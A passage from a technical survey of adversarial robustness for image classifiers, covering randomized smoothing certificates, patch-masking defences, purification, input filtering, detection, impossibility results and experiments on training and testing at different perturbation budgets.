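Only the L2 size of δ appears in the result because a Gaussian cloud has the same shape in every direction. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the region can't be larger without further knowledge of f, because for every perturbation longer than R, some base classifier with the same p would fail. So the shape of the noise determines which type of perturbation the guarantee covers, and σ scales the size it covers.

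An L2 certificate still covers some L∞ perturbations. If none of an image's d values changes by more than a, the perturbation's L2 size is at most a√d, so a certificate of radius R covers every L∞ perturbation up to R/√d. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55.4, and the certificate above covers about 5.35/255, two-thirds of the usual L∞ budget. For an ImageNet image of 224 × 224 pixels, √d is about 388, and the same R covers only 0.8/255, which is less than the smallest change an image file can store.

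The comparison slightly understates smoothing because it holds σ fixed, although larger images tolerate more noise. Cohen and colleagues proved that doubling an image's width and height allows twice the noise, and so twice the L2 radius, without changing the predictions. But √d also doubles, so the guaranteed L∞ radius does not change. Some impossibility proofs set firmer limits on smoothing in high dimension.

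More noise allows a larger certified radius but lowers accuracy. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that Cohen and colleagues' models classified correctly with a certificate at each L2 perturbation size.

| σ | No attack | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 22 | 8 |
| 1.00 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 22 | 14 |

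The zeros come from the sampling. Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the certificate uses a lower bound estimated from 100,000 noisy copies, with at most a 0.1% chance of error. If all the copies receive the same label, the bound is about 0.99993 and R is about 3.8σ, which is the largest radius this many copies can certify, however robust the model is. With only 1,000 copies, the maximum would be about 2.5σ, so using 100 times as many copies raises it by only about half.

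On ImageNet, the model with σ = 1 had 44% clean accuracy and 12% certified accuracy at the usual L2 budget of 3.0. Certifying each image took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time. Predicting without certifying needs far fewer noisy copies of the image, but with 100 copies a model with σ = 0.25 abstained on 12% of images. An attacker can also make the classifier abstain by using a perturbation slightly smaller than the certified radius R to bring the vote close to a tie. The certificate does not rule this out.

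Training also depends on the choice of σ. An ordinary network classifies pictures this noisy badly because it wasn't trained on them, so Cohen and colleagues trained f on noisy pictures. Certified accuracy fell when the noise in training differed from the noise in use.

### Smoothing with other kinds of noise

If Gaussian noise leads to an L2 guarantee, other noise may suit other norms. Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, collect the known formulas. Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and longer tails than a bell curve, gives a certificate in L1:

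R₁ = −b · ln(2(1 − p))

where b is the scale of the noise. To compare it with the example above, take Laplace noise with the same standard deviation of 0.5, which makes b about 0.35, and keep p = 0.99. R₁ is then about 1.38. The Gaussian certificate of 1.16 also holds in L1, since no perturbation has an L1 size smaller than its L2 size, so the better-matched noise gains about a fifth. Both figures are far below the usual L1 budget of 12.

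Hong and colleagues' own contribution is to give each colour value a different amount of noise, on the grounds that some pixels matter more to the answer than others. If value i receives noise with a multiplier sᵢ, the guarantee becomes

‖(δ₁/s₁, δ₂/s₂, …)‖ₚ ≤ R

with R taken from the corresponding formula for uniform noise. The certified region is stretched along the noisier values. Suppose that a picture had just two values, with Gaussian noise of 0.1 on the first and 0.4 on the second, and that p = 0.99. The first value could then change by up to 0.23 on its own and the second by up to 0.93. The largest ordinary L2 ball inside this region has a radius of only 0.23, set by the value with the least noise.

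The method can still enlarge that ball if moving noise away from the important pixels raises p enough. Hong and colleagues report a relative improvement in certified accuracy of up to 182.6% over earlier smoothing methods at large radii. The definition of "radius" matters in such comparisons, since a stretched region can have a large volume while the ball inside it stays small.

The theorem assumes that the noise pattern stays fixed while the attacker changes the picture. If a network sets the pattern for each input, the attacked picture could receive different noise from the clean one, so the proof needs an extra step. Hong and colleagues treat that version separately.

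### Masking out patches

A patch occupies one small region, and covering that region removes it. But the defender doesn't know where the patch is, so Xiang and colleagues' PatchCleanser tries masks at many positions and uses a second round of masks to work out which result to trust.

The masks have to form a covering set, in which at least one mask hides the whole patch wherever the attacker puts it. Trying every position would be too slow (about 40,000 for a 24 × 24 mask on a 224 × 224 picture), so PatchCleanser uses fewer, wider masks. If the patch is at most p pixels wide and neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, each mask must have a width of at least

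m = p + s − 1

*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with 32 × 32 pixel images and a 5 × 5 patch. The masks are 9 × 9 and start five pixels apart, so the first covers columns 0 to 8 and the second covers columns 5 to 13. A patch that extends past the right edge of the first mask must start at column 5 or later, so it fits inside the second mask or a later one. There are six mask positions in each direction, for a total of 36 masks.

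PatchCleanser then classifies a picture as follows:

1. Apply each mask on its own and record the 36 answers. If they all agree, return that answer.
2. Otherwise, note the majority answer and the masks that led to a different one.
3. For each of those dissenting masks, keep it in place and add every mask in the set as a second one. If all the answers still match the dissenting answer, return it.
4. If no dissenting answer passes this test, return the majority answer.

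One round of masking would not be enough. The attacker may control the predictions under every mask that leaves the patch visible, so the one prediction made with the patch hidden could differ from all the others.

The proof needs one condition, which the defender checks on the clean picture: the classifier must give the right answer under every pair of masks, including a mask paired with itself. With 36 masks that means 666 checks. If they all succeed, no patch of the assumed size can produce a wrong answer at any of the three exits:

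- **All 36 answers agree on a wrong label.** This can't happen, because one mask hides the patch completely. What remains is a masked clean picture, which the classifier gets right.
- **A wrong dissenting answer passes the second round.** This can't happen either. One of the second masks hides the patch and brings back the right answer, which breaks the agreement.
- **A wrong majority wins by default.** The right answer would then have been among the dissenters. The mask behind it has already removed the patch, so every second mask also gives the right answer, and PatchCleanser would have returned it in step 3.

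The argument holds for any patch content and for an attacker who knows everything about the defence. On ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues reached 83.9% clean accuracy and certified 62.1% of images against a square patch covering 2% of each image.

The defence sets its assumption about size through p. In the traffic-sign example, a 6 × 6 patch that starts at column 4 fits inside neither the first mask nor the second. Without one mask that hides the whole patch, none of the three steps holds. Two small stickers far apart cause the same failure, as does a faint change across the whole picture. Xiang and colleagues also analyse sets of masks for other shapes and for two patches, but the defender must choose the set beforehand. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends the method to pictures with several labels, therefore treats the patch size as a security parameter.

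Assuming a larger patch as a precaution makes pictures harder to certify. Covering a 10 × 10 patch with the same 36 masks would require 13 × 13 masks, each hiding 17% of the picture instead of 8%. The certificate would then depend on the model answering correctly with up to a third of the picture missing. *CertMask* (2025), a more recent masking defence, gives some idea of the effect. Its certified accuracy was 68.5%, 61.4% and 54.3% with masks of size 56, 88 and 120, although its clean accuracy fell by only about two points.

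Masking also assumes that a picture contains redundant information. Traffic signs contain little, because the symbol in the middle decides the class. Saxena and colleagues found that PatchCleanser with normally trained classifiers certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of signs. It certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs in their test, since signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same once a mask hides the digits. Training the classifiers on pictures covered by random pairs of PatchCleanser's masks raised the certified share to between 53.5% and 60.0%.

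They also ran actual patch attacks, and the better retrained model scored 85.7% against them. That figure deserves less weight than the 60.0% certified for the same model, because the attack targeted the classifier without its masks. An attack that accounted for the masks might lower accuracy further, but not below 60.0% on those test signs with a patch of the assumed size.

### Purification

Purification leaves the classifier alone and tries to restore the clean picture first. The best-known version is DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022. It uses a diffusion model to clean the picture:

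1. Add Gaussian noise to the incoming picture, up to a chosen level.
2. Run the diffusion model from that level back to zero noise.
3. Classify the result.

The noise level must be high enough to drown out the perturbation, so that the model removes both together, but low enough to leave the content recognisable. With too much noise, the model fills in missing details from its training and may turn a cat into a dog. Larger perturbations need more noise, so choosing a noise level assumes a perturbation size, even though the defender never specifies an ε.

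The noise does not fully drown the attacker's pattern. Someone who knows both the clean picture and the attacked one, and has to guess which of them lies under the noise, can be right with probability at most Φ(‖δ‖₂/2σ), where δ is the attacker's change and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the attacker has moved every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255, that probability is more than 99.9% at σ = 0.25, and still 81% at σ = 1, which is enough noise to ruin most small pictures. Purification works when the diffusion model, which has learned what pictures look like, removes the pattern along with the noise, but there is no guarantee that it will remove a pattern designed with the model in mind.

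Combining denoising with randomized smoothing can give a guarantee. Cohen and colleagues' theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier f, so f can be a denoiser followed by an ordinary classifier. Classifying many noisy copies of the input and taking the majority vote then gives an L2 radius as before, with the usual extra computation.

Purification is attractive because the diffusion model learns only from clean pictures, so its training doesn't depend on any particular attack type. *AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes several successors that give up some of this independence. Some use the classifier's confidence to guide the denoising, and others fine-tune the purifier on an adversarial loss, which makes training depend on a chosen attack again.

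Dou and colleagues rely on a different property of clean pictures. They use a model that hides some blocks of a picture and reconstructs them from the visible blocks. On clean pictures the model draws mostly on similar blocks, but a perturbation too faint to see made it draw on distant, unrelated ones and reconstruct the picture badly. Their method adjusts the incoming picture to undo this distortion. It assumes that an attack disturbs the relations between blocks, but makes no explicit assumption about a norm. An attacker who knows that the method depends on these relations could look for perturbations that fool the classifier while leaving the relations mostly intact.

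### Filtering the input

Simpler filters predate purification and need very little compute. JPEG compression rounds the coefficients of each block to multiples of a fixed step, which removes fine detail and may remove the perturbation too. *MAPE* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes JPEG compression as a defence against perturbations with low budgets. Blurring also removes fine detail, by averaging each pixel with its neighbours.

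Quantization rounds colour values, so its effect depends on the size of the perturbation. Suppose that a filter keeps only 8 of the 256 levels, so that neighbouring levels are about 36 steps apart. If an attacker raises a value by 8 steps, rounding removes the change unless the value crosses the midpoint between two levels. For values spread evenly over the range, that happens about 22% of the time. Rounding removes the other 78% of the changes but enlarges those that remain from 8 steps to 36, so the perturbation becomes sparser while the average change stays at 8 steps. An attacker who knows the levels can alter more of the rounded values by choosing whether to raise or lower each one, since about 44% of the values lie within 8 steps of a midpoint. Coarser rounding lets fewer changes through, but it also removes more detail from the picture.

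Other filters change the picture randomly, for example by slightly rotating, scaling or shifting it, so that a finely tuned pattern no longer lines up. According to Liu and colleagues, these filters work about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar attacks, but not especially well on either, and they reduce clean accuracy.

Learned filters are more specialised. The MAPE filter is a network that estimates the perturbation in a picture and subtracts it. It is trained on attacks against existing classifiers. Liu and colleagues found that a filter trained on attacks against one classifier did much worse on attacks against another, so they rotate among several classifiers during training, choosing each to differ as much as possible from the one before.

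MAPE is meant only for transferred attacks, where the attacker has access to neither the target model nor the filter. This assumption about the attacker's knowledge matters as much as assumptions about perturbation size. An attacker with the complete system can treat the filter as the model's first layer and attack the two together, and many filters that looked strong have failed against this kind of attack.

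### Detection and rejection

All of these defences aim to label an attacked picture correctly. A system can instead refuse to answer. A detector computes a score for each picture, and the system rejects any picture whose score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. An attack then succeeds only if the system accepts the picture and mislabels it. The defender usually sets the threshold on clean pictures so that the system rejects only a small share of them, and this step doesn't involve a perturbation size.

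A detector's assumption about perturbation size tends to come from its training. A network trained to separate clean images from PGD examples at 8/255 learns what those examples look like, but images with fainter, larger or sparser perturbations may resemble neither group.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020) tried to get around this in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*. They use the classifier's own confidence, the probability of its top answer, as the score. Ordinary adversarial training asks for a confident, correct answer right up to the edge of the budget and says nothing about what comes after. Their method asks the model to become less sure as the perturbation grows, until at the edge it gives every label the same probability. With ten labels, the target for an attacked picture is

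w · (1 for the correct label, 0 for the rest) + (1 − w)/10 for every label

w = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞/ε))ᵏ

With k = 10, the target probability of the correct label falls quickly, to 64% when the perturbation uses 5% of the budget, 41% at 10% of the budget, and practically 10%, the same as random guessing, at half the budget or more. The attack used in training searches for the perturbation that maximises the probability of the most likely wrong label. Half of each batch stays clean so that the model remains confident about ordinary pictures.

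This defence assumes that a model trained to give low confidence at ε will also do so at 2ε, or under a sparse change absent from training. There is some reason to expect this, unlike for a model trained to give high confidence at ε. But the training loss contains only L∞ perturbations up to ε, as in ordinary adversarial training, and nothing in it prevents confidence from rising again further out. A fair test therefore needs attacks that search for confident wrong answers, because an attack that stops at the first wrong answer will often find one that the confidence threshold rejects.

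Rejection has an advantage at large perturbation sizes. When a perturbation has made an image of a frog look halfway to a deer, no label is clearly right, but adversarial training still trains the model to give one. A system that can reject the input doesn't have to choose a label.

Xiang and colleagues object that if a defence can reject inputs, an attacker can make it reject everything. They note that this may be as harmful as a wrong answer where no person can take over, as in a fully driverless car, so they designed PatchCleanser to always return a label.

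## What has been proved about conflicts and limits

None of these defences protects against every perturbation. Showing that every model must have such a gap requires a proof, because experiments only test particular models. The proofs so far concern either artificial data or one family of defences, so how far they apply in practice depends on how closely real images and models fit their assumptions.

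### Dense against sparse changes

Tramèr and Boneh call two perturbation types mutually exclusive if no model has a lower average error against the two than a model that ignores its input. With two equally common labels, every model's average error is then at least one half.

They proved that such pairs exist for an artificial data set that Tsipras and colleagues had devised earlier. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input consists of one strong feature x₀ and d weak ones:

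x₀ = y with probability p₀, and −y otherwise

x₁, …, x_d ~ N(yη, 1), where η = α/√d

Here N(yη, 1) is a normal distribution with mean yη and standard deviation 1, and α is a constant. A single weak feature is nearly useless for predicting the label, because its mean is tiny compared with its standard deviation, but the sum of all d weak features predicts the label well.

When d = 10,000 and α = 2, η = 0.02. If y = +1, the sum of the weak features has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 100, and its sign gives the right label 97.7% of the time. An L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.04 can lower every weak feature by that amount, which reduces the mean of the sum by 400 to −200 and accuracy to 2.3%. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can lower the sum by only 2, which barely changes accuracy. However, the L1 attacker can use the whole budget on x₀ and turn +1 into −1, while the L∞ attacker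 cannot change the sign of x₀, because x₀ is always +1 or −1 and can be moved by only 0.04.

The theorem shows that combining the two kinds of feature cannot make a model robust to both attacks. If the L∞ budget is 2η and the L1 budget is 2, every classifier has an average error of at least 1/2 across the two attacks.

The proof compares two cases. In the first, the label is +1 and the attacker uses the L∞ budget to make the weak features look like those of a −1 input, while x₀ still points to +1. In the second, the label is −1 and the attacker uses the L1 budget to reverse x₀, so again x₀ points to +1 and the weak features to −1, with exactly the same probabilities. The model cannot distinguish the two cases, so any answer that is right in one is wrong in the other. The same argument works with the labels swapped. The model's accuracies under the two attacks therefore add up to 1, and a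 stronger attack could only lower them.

The conflict comes from how the norms measure the two changes:

| Change, with d = 10,000 and α = 2 | L1 size | L2 size | L∞ size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift all the weak features to match the other label | 400 | 4 | 0.04 |
| Reverse x₀ | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Shifting the weak features takes a perturbation of Lp size 2α · d^(1/p − 1/2). This size grows with d when p is below 2, shrinks when p is above 2 and stays constant when p is 2. Tramèr and Boneh use this scaling to extend the conflict to other pairs of norms Lp and Lq with 1/p + 1/q = 1 and p below 2.

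Whether robustness to the two attacks conflicts depends on their budgets as well as their norms. If the L1 budget is below 1, the attacker cannot change the sign of x₀, and a model that uses only x₀ keeps its accuracy of p₀ under both attacks.

Tramèr and Boneh say that such distributions are much simpler than real data and need not be evidence that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. They hypothesise only that current models may rely on superficial statistics of pictures that share some properties with this data set. In the data set, the two attacks together can falsify every feature. Photographs seem to be different at the usual budgets, since a person can still name the object after a faint shift of every pixel or a change to a few of them. Some information must survive both changes, and the theorem does not rule out a model that uses it. In their training experiments, the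 defences conflicted only partly, and defending against several attack types at once usually added 5 to 10 points of error.

### Noise against rotations and shifts

Their next theorem pairs L∞ noise with small rotations and shifts. The features now lie on a grid, and x₀ follows a normal distribution with mean y and standard deviation 1/α. The weak features are interchangeable, so rearranging them changes nothing a model could use. A rotation or shift therefore matters only because it moves x₀, which has N possible positions. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give N = 49.

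A model can resist these moves by ignoring all N positions and adding up the remaining weak features, but then the L∞ attacker can mislead it. If it relies on x₀ instead, the spatial attacker can hide x₀ among the weak features. For any classifier, the average error is at least

1/2 − O(1/√N)

where the last term is a shortfall that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N or faster. The shortfall exists because hiding x₀ is imperfect. Among many positions, one unusual value is hard to distinguish from the ordinary spread of the weak features, but with few positions a model can sometimes spot it.

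Tramèr and Boneh estimated the size of the effect at N = 49 numerically, since the theorem alone does not give it. They used α = 2 and at least 200 weak features. One classifier had an error below 10% against the L∞ attack and a different one had an error below 10% against the spatial attack, but any single classifier must have an average error of at least about 42.5% across the two. This is slightly better than guessing, so the two attack types are nearly, but not completely, mutually exclusive.

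### Blended attacks

Blending two Lp attacks gains nothing against a linear classifier, but Tramèr and Boneh constructed a case in which a blend defeats every possible model, although some model has fair accuracy when the attacker must choose one type per input. It uses the same data set with α = 2, p₀ of about 0.977 and at least 200 weak features. The budgets are 3/√d in L∞ and 3 in L1. The model is

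sign(3 · sign(x₀) + (2/√d) · Σᵢ xᵢ)

where the sum runs over the weak features. It is right on about 99% of clean inputs and on at least 65% when the attacker may use whichever type works better. Taking the sign of x₀ limits the damage, because however far the attacker moves x₀, the score changes by no more than 6.

An attacker who blends the types can use two-thirds of the L∞ budget to move the mean of every weak feature to zero, and a third of the L1 budget to set x₀ to zero. The perturbed inputs then have the same distribution for both labels, so no model can do better than 50%. This example is artificial too, but it proves that a model can have union accuracy above chance and still do no better than chance against blends, even when both types are Lp-bounded.

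### Why smoothing certificates shrink in high dimension

Cohen and colleagues suspected that randomized smoothing with non-Gaussian noise would give similar certificates for norms other than L2. Three papers from 2020 proved, without relying on an artificial data set, that for Lp norms with p above 2, including L∞, the known kind of certificate gets weaker as the number of input values d grows.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, start from the requirement that a certificate hold for every base classifier. The noise must then look almost the same after any permitted perturbation, because otherwise some base classifier could detect the shift and change its answer. In L∞, a perturbation that moves every value by ε has an L2 length of ε√d, and at least d/2 such perturbations point in directions at right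 angles to each other. The noise has to be wide in all of them. For 99% of the values, its variance must be at least of the order of

d^(1 − 2/p) · ε² · (1 − δ)/δ²

where δ is the lead that the winning label must have over the runner-up. For L∞ the variance grows in proportion to d, while colour values stay between 0 and 1, so the noise eventually drowns the picture.

The phrase "of the order of" omits a small constant: the proof gives an average variance of at least 1/800 of this expression, and Blum and colleagues did not try to improve that figure. For an ImageNet picture, with the usual budget of 4/255 and a lead of 0.5, the proof requires a standard deviation of only about 0.3, which a classifier can tolerate, whereas Gaussian smoothing would need about 9. The proof settles what happens as pictures grow without limit, but it leaves a wide gap between these two figures at the sizes in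 use.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, give a tighter figure for a narrower class of noise, in which every colour value receives independent noise from the same symmetric distribution. Let P₁ and P₂ be the probabilities of the two most likely labels. The certified Lp radius is then at most

σ / (2√2 · d^(1/2 − 1/p)) · (1/√(1 − P₁) + 1/√P₂)

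With σ = 0.5, P₁ = 0.99 and P₂ = 0.01, the L∞ radius cannot exceed 16.3/255 on CIFAR-10 or 2.3/255 on ImageNet. The Gaussian certificate gives a radius about a third of each limit. With these values, no noise of this class could certify the usual ImageNet perturbation budget.

The argument uses a base classifier that adds up the colour values. Independent noise gives the sum a standard deviation of σ√d. An attacker who adds *a* to every value raises the sum by *ad*, which exceeds the noise once *a* is above about σ/√d. The weak features of Tramèr and Boneh fail in the same way.

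Kumar and colleagues concluded that researchers should develop noise that depends on the input. In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) proved a more general theorem that already covers such noise. It applies to any scheme that uses only the probabilities of the labels under noise and still lets some base classifier tell distant inputs apart. No such scheme can certify useful accuracy at an L∞ radius above the order of 1/√d, or at an L1 or L2 radius that grows with d. Gaussian noise already achieves these rates, so a better distribution can improve only the constant factor.

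L2 certificates are also limited. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) quotes a result that, for any continuous noise symmetric about zero, the certified radius is less than 5/√d times the radius of a ball that holds roughly a share P₁ of the noise. For Gaussian noise, that ball has a radius of about σ√d, so the certified radius stays below about 5σ in any dimension.

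### What the smoothing limits leave open

Larger pictures tolerate more noise, which might offset the loss. Kumar and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-10 pictures at 8 × 8, 16 × 16 and 32 × 32 pixels. At a fixed noise level, the certified radius rose with resolution, even for norms above L2, because noise interfered less with classifying larger versions of the same picture. The advantage nearly disappeared when they compared CIFAR-10 with ImageNet. The typical L2 radius was not much larger on ImageNet, so the radius in higher norms fell almost as fast as the formula predicts. Their explanation is that people generally use high-resolution data for tasks that need the extra detail.

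On small images, smoothing can still certify a modest L∞ budget. Blum and colleagues combined it with TRADES training and certified 62.6% of CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255, a quarter of the usual budget, with 78.8% clean accuracy. They also suggest reducing the dimension of images before adding noise.

The proofs limit what can be certified from label probabilities. A small certificate does not mean that an attack exists just outside it, because a trained network may be much better than the worst case the certificate assumes. More information about the network could therefore justify a larger radius. Yang and colleagues mention an existing method that collects such information but runs about 100 times slower. They also leave open whether the barrier applies to all problems with more than two labels, though their theorem covers current certificates, which compare only the top two. *Intriguing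 Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) partly answers this question for noise that varies with the input, showing that estimating the runner-up's probability properly does not remove the dependence on dimension.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, obtain the extra information by classifying a second set of noisy copies, with noise from a different distribution. They use a variant of Gaussian noise, cut off beyond a certain length for the second set. If the base classifier makes essentially no errors on noise shorter than the cut-off, and d is large enough, the certified L2 radius is at least

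0.02σ√d

Dividing by √d gives an L∞ radius of 0.02σ, which no longer shrinks as images get larger. With σ = 0.5, the radius would be about 2.5/255.

The assumption is demanding because most Gaussian noise has a length close to σ√d, which is near the cut-off. Li and colleagues found signs that a well-trained ImageNet classifier may meet the assumption for a significant share of inputs. In their experiments, the method also certified larger radii than standard smoothing on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. So the 2020 barrier holds for certificates that use only label probabilities, but at least one method can get past it for classifiers that behave well under noise.

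### A geometric account of why models fail

None of these results explains why trained networks are so fragile. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose that networks are fragile because they assign far too many inputs to each class. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs for which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9.

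To explore this set, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network is confident enough, then repeat the process up to a million times. They measure the number of dimensions that the resulting images span with the participation ratio:

(Σⱼ λⱼ)² / Σⱼ λⱼ²

where the λⱼ are the variances of the images along their principal directions. The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies in one direction, and equals the number of directions if they all vary equally.

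The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy, and about 10 for natural pictures of one class. A different estimate, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for natural pictures. On ImageNet, a standard network's manifold spanned more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, produced similarly large sets, even for a prompt of random letters.

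Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so on this account the network classifies exponentially more images as cats than people do, and most of these images look like noise. If they fill nearly the whole space, any picture of a dog is close to an image that the network classifies as a cat.

Salvatore and colleagues make this precise in a toy model where the class region is a randomly placed ellipsoid with d dimensions, in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

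(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Two random values between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6. Each of the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no width therefore adds 1/6. In the other d directions, the point lies about √(d/6) from the centre, and only the part beyond the radius counts.

For CIFAR-10, the first term is 509 when d = 20 and 2 when d = 3,060. With radii chosen to match the estimated volume of the standard network's region, the total squared distance falls from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. An L∞ perturbation that moves every value by 8/255 has a squared length of about 3, so even the nearest full-dimensional ellipsoid is about four times as far away as a usual attack can reach. The toy model accounts for the direction of the effect but not for how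 small adversarial perturbations are.

The evidence about real networks is correlational. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had manifolds with fewer dimensions, and these manifolds were further from random noise. The measured squared distances ranged from near zero to about 600 and are upper bounds, because the search may miss a closer point. Distances from natural pictures were slightly shorter but followed the same pattern. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250. Their samples looked recognisable only for a few classes, such as a deer from a manifold with a ratio of 80.

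These networks were not trained to have low-dimensional manifolds, so the link between low dimension and robustness was not built in. But nobody has tested whether lowering the dimension alone makes a network more robust, and adversarial training could change both. The probability cut-off of 0.9 may also contribute to the link. Robust networks usually give the correct class a probability of only 60% to 70%, so the cut-off selects more extreme inputs for them than for standard networks. The study left out models that mask their gradients because sampling from them would take much more computation.

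Low dimension does not seem to be strictly necessary for robustness. One of the networks had 43.21% robust accuracy at 8/255, although the participation ratios of its ten classes ranged from 1,397 to 3,016. Salvatore and colleagues' stronger claim, that full robustness requires manifolds about as small as those of natural images, remains a hypothesis.

Unlike the theorems of Tramèr and Boneh, the account also suggests that shrinking the region should help against dense and sparse changes together, because a region at L2 distance r from a picture is at least r away in L1 and at least r/√D away in L∞. The comparison doesn't test this prediction, since all its robust accuracies are for L∞ at 8/255.

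## Experiments that train at one size and test at another

The simplest way to measure how much robustness a network keeps when the attacker's budget differs from its training budget is to train several copies at different budgets and attack every copy at every budget. Hou and Liu did this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a small standard image network, and L∞ budgets from 0 to 8/255. They attacked with 20 steps of PGD (PGD-20). The table gives the percentage of test images that each copy classified correctly.

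| Training budget | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 95.1 | 57.9 | 8.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 1/255 | 93.1 | 86.8 | 76.8 | 51.0 | 20.5 |
| 2/255 | 91.1 | 85.8 | 79.3 | 61.4 | 28.7 |
| 4/255 | 88.5 | 83.9 | 78.6 | 65.5 | 36.6 |
| 8/255 | 84.1 | 80.3 | 75.8 | 65.7 | 43.1 |

Training against small perturbations partly protects a model against larger ones. Against attacks of size 8/255, the model trained at that size scored 43.1%. The model trained at 4/255 scored 36.6%, or 85% of that, and the model trained at 1/255 scored 20.5%, almost half.

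A model trained at ε has considerable resistance to attacks slightly larger than ε, and this resistance fades steadily as the attacks grow. Hou and Liu's model trained at 4/255 scored 65.5%, 58.2%, 50.6%, 43.3% and 36.6% against attacks of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8/255, a loss of about seven points per step. Their model trained at 8/255 lost a little under six points per step over the same range, which was all within its training budget.

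Training at a larger perturbation size than the test size is safer than the reverse, because every perturbation within 1/255 is also within 8/255. The model trained at 8/255 scored 80.3% at 1/255, against 86.8% for the model trained at 1/255. The gap comes from its accuracy on clean images, which was 9 points lower than that of the model trained at 1/255 and 11 points lower than with ordinary training. The attack lowered its accuracy by only 3.8 points, compared with 6.3 for the model trained at 1/255. At 4/255, the model trained at 8/255 did as well as the model trained at that size.

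The pattern is similar under AutoAttack. When tested at 8/255, networks trained at 1/255, 4/255 and 8/255 had accuracies of 7.1%, 26.8% and 31.3%, respectively. A larger network did not improve transfer to larger perturbations. WideResNet-28-10 had 14.1% accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255 after training at 1/255, compared with 45.1% after training at 8/255.

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), which tested models trained at 0.1 and 0.2 with PGD-20, concludes that robustness "does not transfer across perturbation budgets". The grid supports a weaker claim, since most of the available robustness survived when the budget doubled from 4/255 to 8/255, but less than half survived when it increased eightfold.

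### Beyond the usual budget

The decline continues past 8/255. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) trained a CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 with ten-step PGD. Under PGD, the model scored 45.9% at 9/255, 30.3% at 13/255 and 17.0% at 17/255.

An obvious response is to train at a larger budget, which Addepalli and colleagues tried with several methods on ResNet-18. They attacked the trained networks at 16/255 with GAMA, a 100-step gradient attack related to PGD, and Square Attack, the black-box part of AutoAttack. The last row of the table is their own method. AWP stands for adversarial weight perturbation, an addition to TRADES that shifts the network's weights in the direction that raises the loss before each update.

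| Training method | Training budget | No attack | GAMA, 8/255 | GAMA, 16/255 | Square, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8/255 | 81.1 | 49.0 | 15.8 | 26.5 |
| PGD | 16/255 | 64.9 | 46.7 | 26.7 | 32.3 |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.5 | 49.6 | 19.3 | 27.8 |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.3 | 35.6 | 10.1 | 18.9 |
| TRADES with AWP | 8/255 | 80.5 | 50.1 | 19.7 | 28.5 |
| TRADES with AWP | 16/255 | 71.6 | 40.9 | 15.9 | 24.2 |
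| Oracle-aligned training | 16/255 | 80.2 | 51.4 | 22.7 | 31.2 |

Under the GAMA attack, a model trained with TRADES at 8/255 had about 50% accuracy at 8/255 and 19% at 16/255. Training with TRADES at 16/255 instead reduced accuracy at 16/255 to 10%. For plain adversarial training with PGD, the larger training budget raised accuracy at 16/255 from 16% to 27% but lowered clean accuracy by 16 points.

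The difference may arise because TRADES has a separate loss term for clean images. When training at 16/255 cannot satisfy both terms, the network can keep its accuracy on clean images while its predictions change under attack. This would fit the smaller drop in clean accuracy, about 5 points, but Addepalli and colleagues did not test the explanation.

*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026), a paper about making data useless for training, includes a control experiment that uses seven-step PGD training on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Clean accuracy was 88.3%, 86.4%, 80.6% and 60.2% at training budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16/255. Each doubling of the budget lowered clean accuracy by more than the last, by about 2, 6 and 20 points.

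### Conflicting labels and oracle-aligned training

Addepalli and colleagues attribute this drawback to the conflict created by training a model to give the original label to an image that has partly changed class.

This conflict gets worse as adversarial training succeeds. An attack on an ordinary network at 16/255 usually looks like noise over an unchanged object. Once the network resists such noise, the attack has to alter features that people also use to recognise the object. Addepalli and colleagues illustrate this with the same kind of artificial data set that Tramèr and Boneh used. An attacker can fool a classifier that relies on the data's one strong feature only by changing that feature, which also changes the label a person would give.

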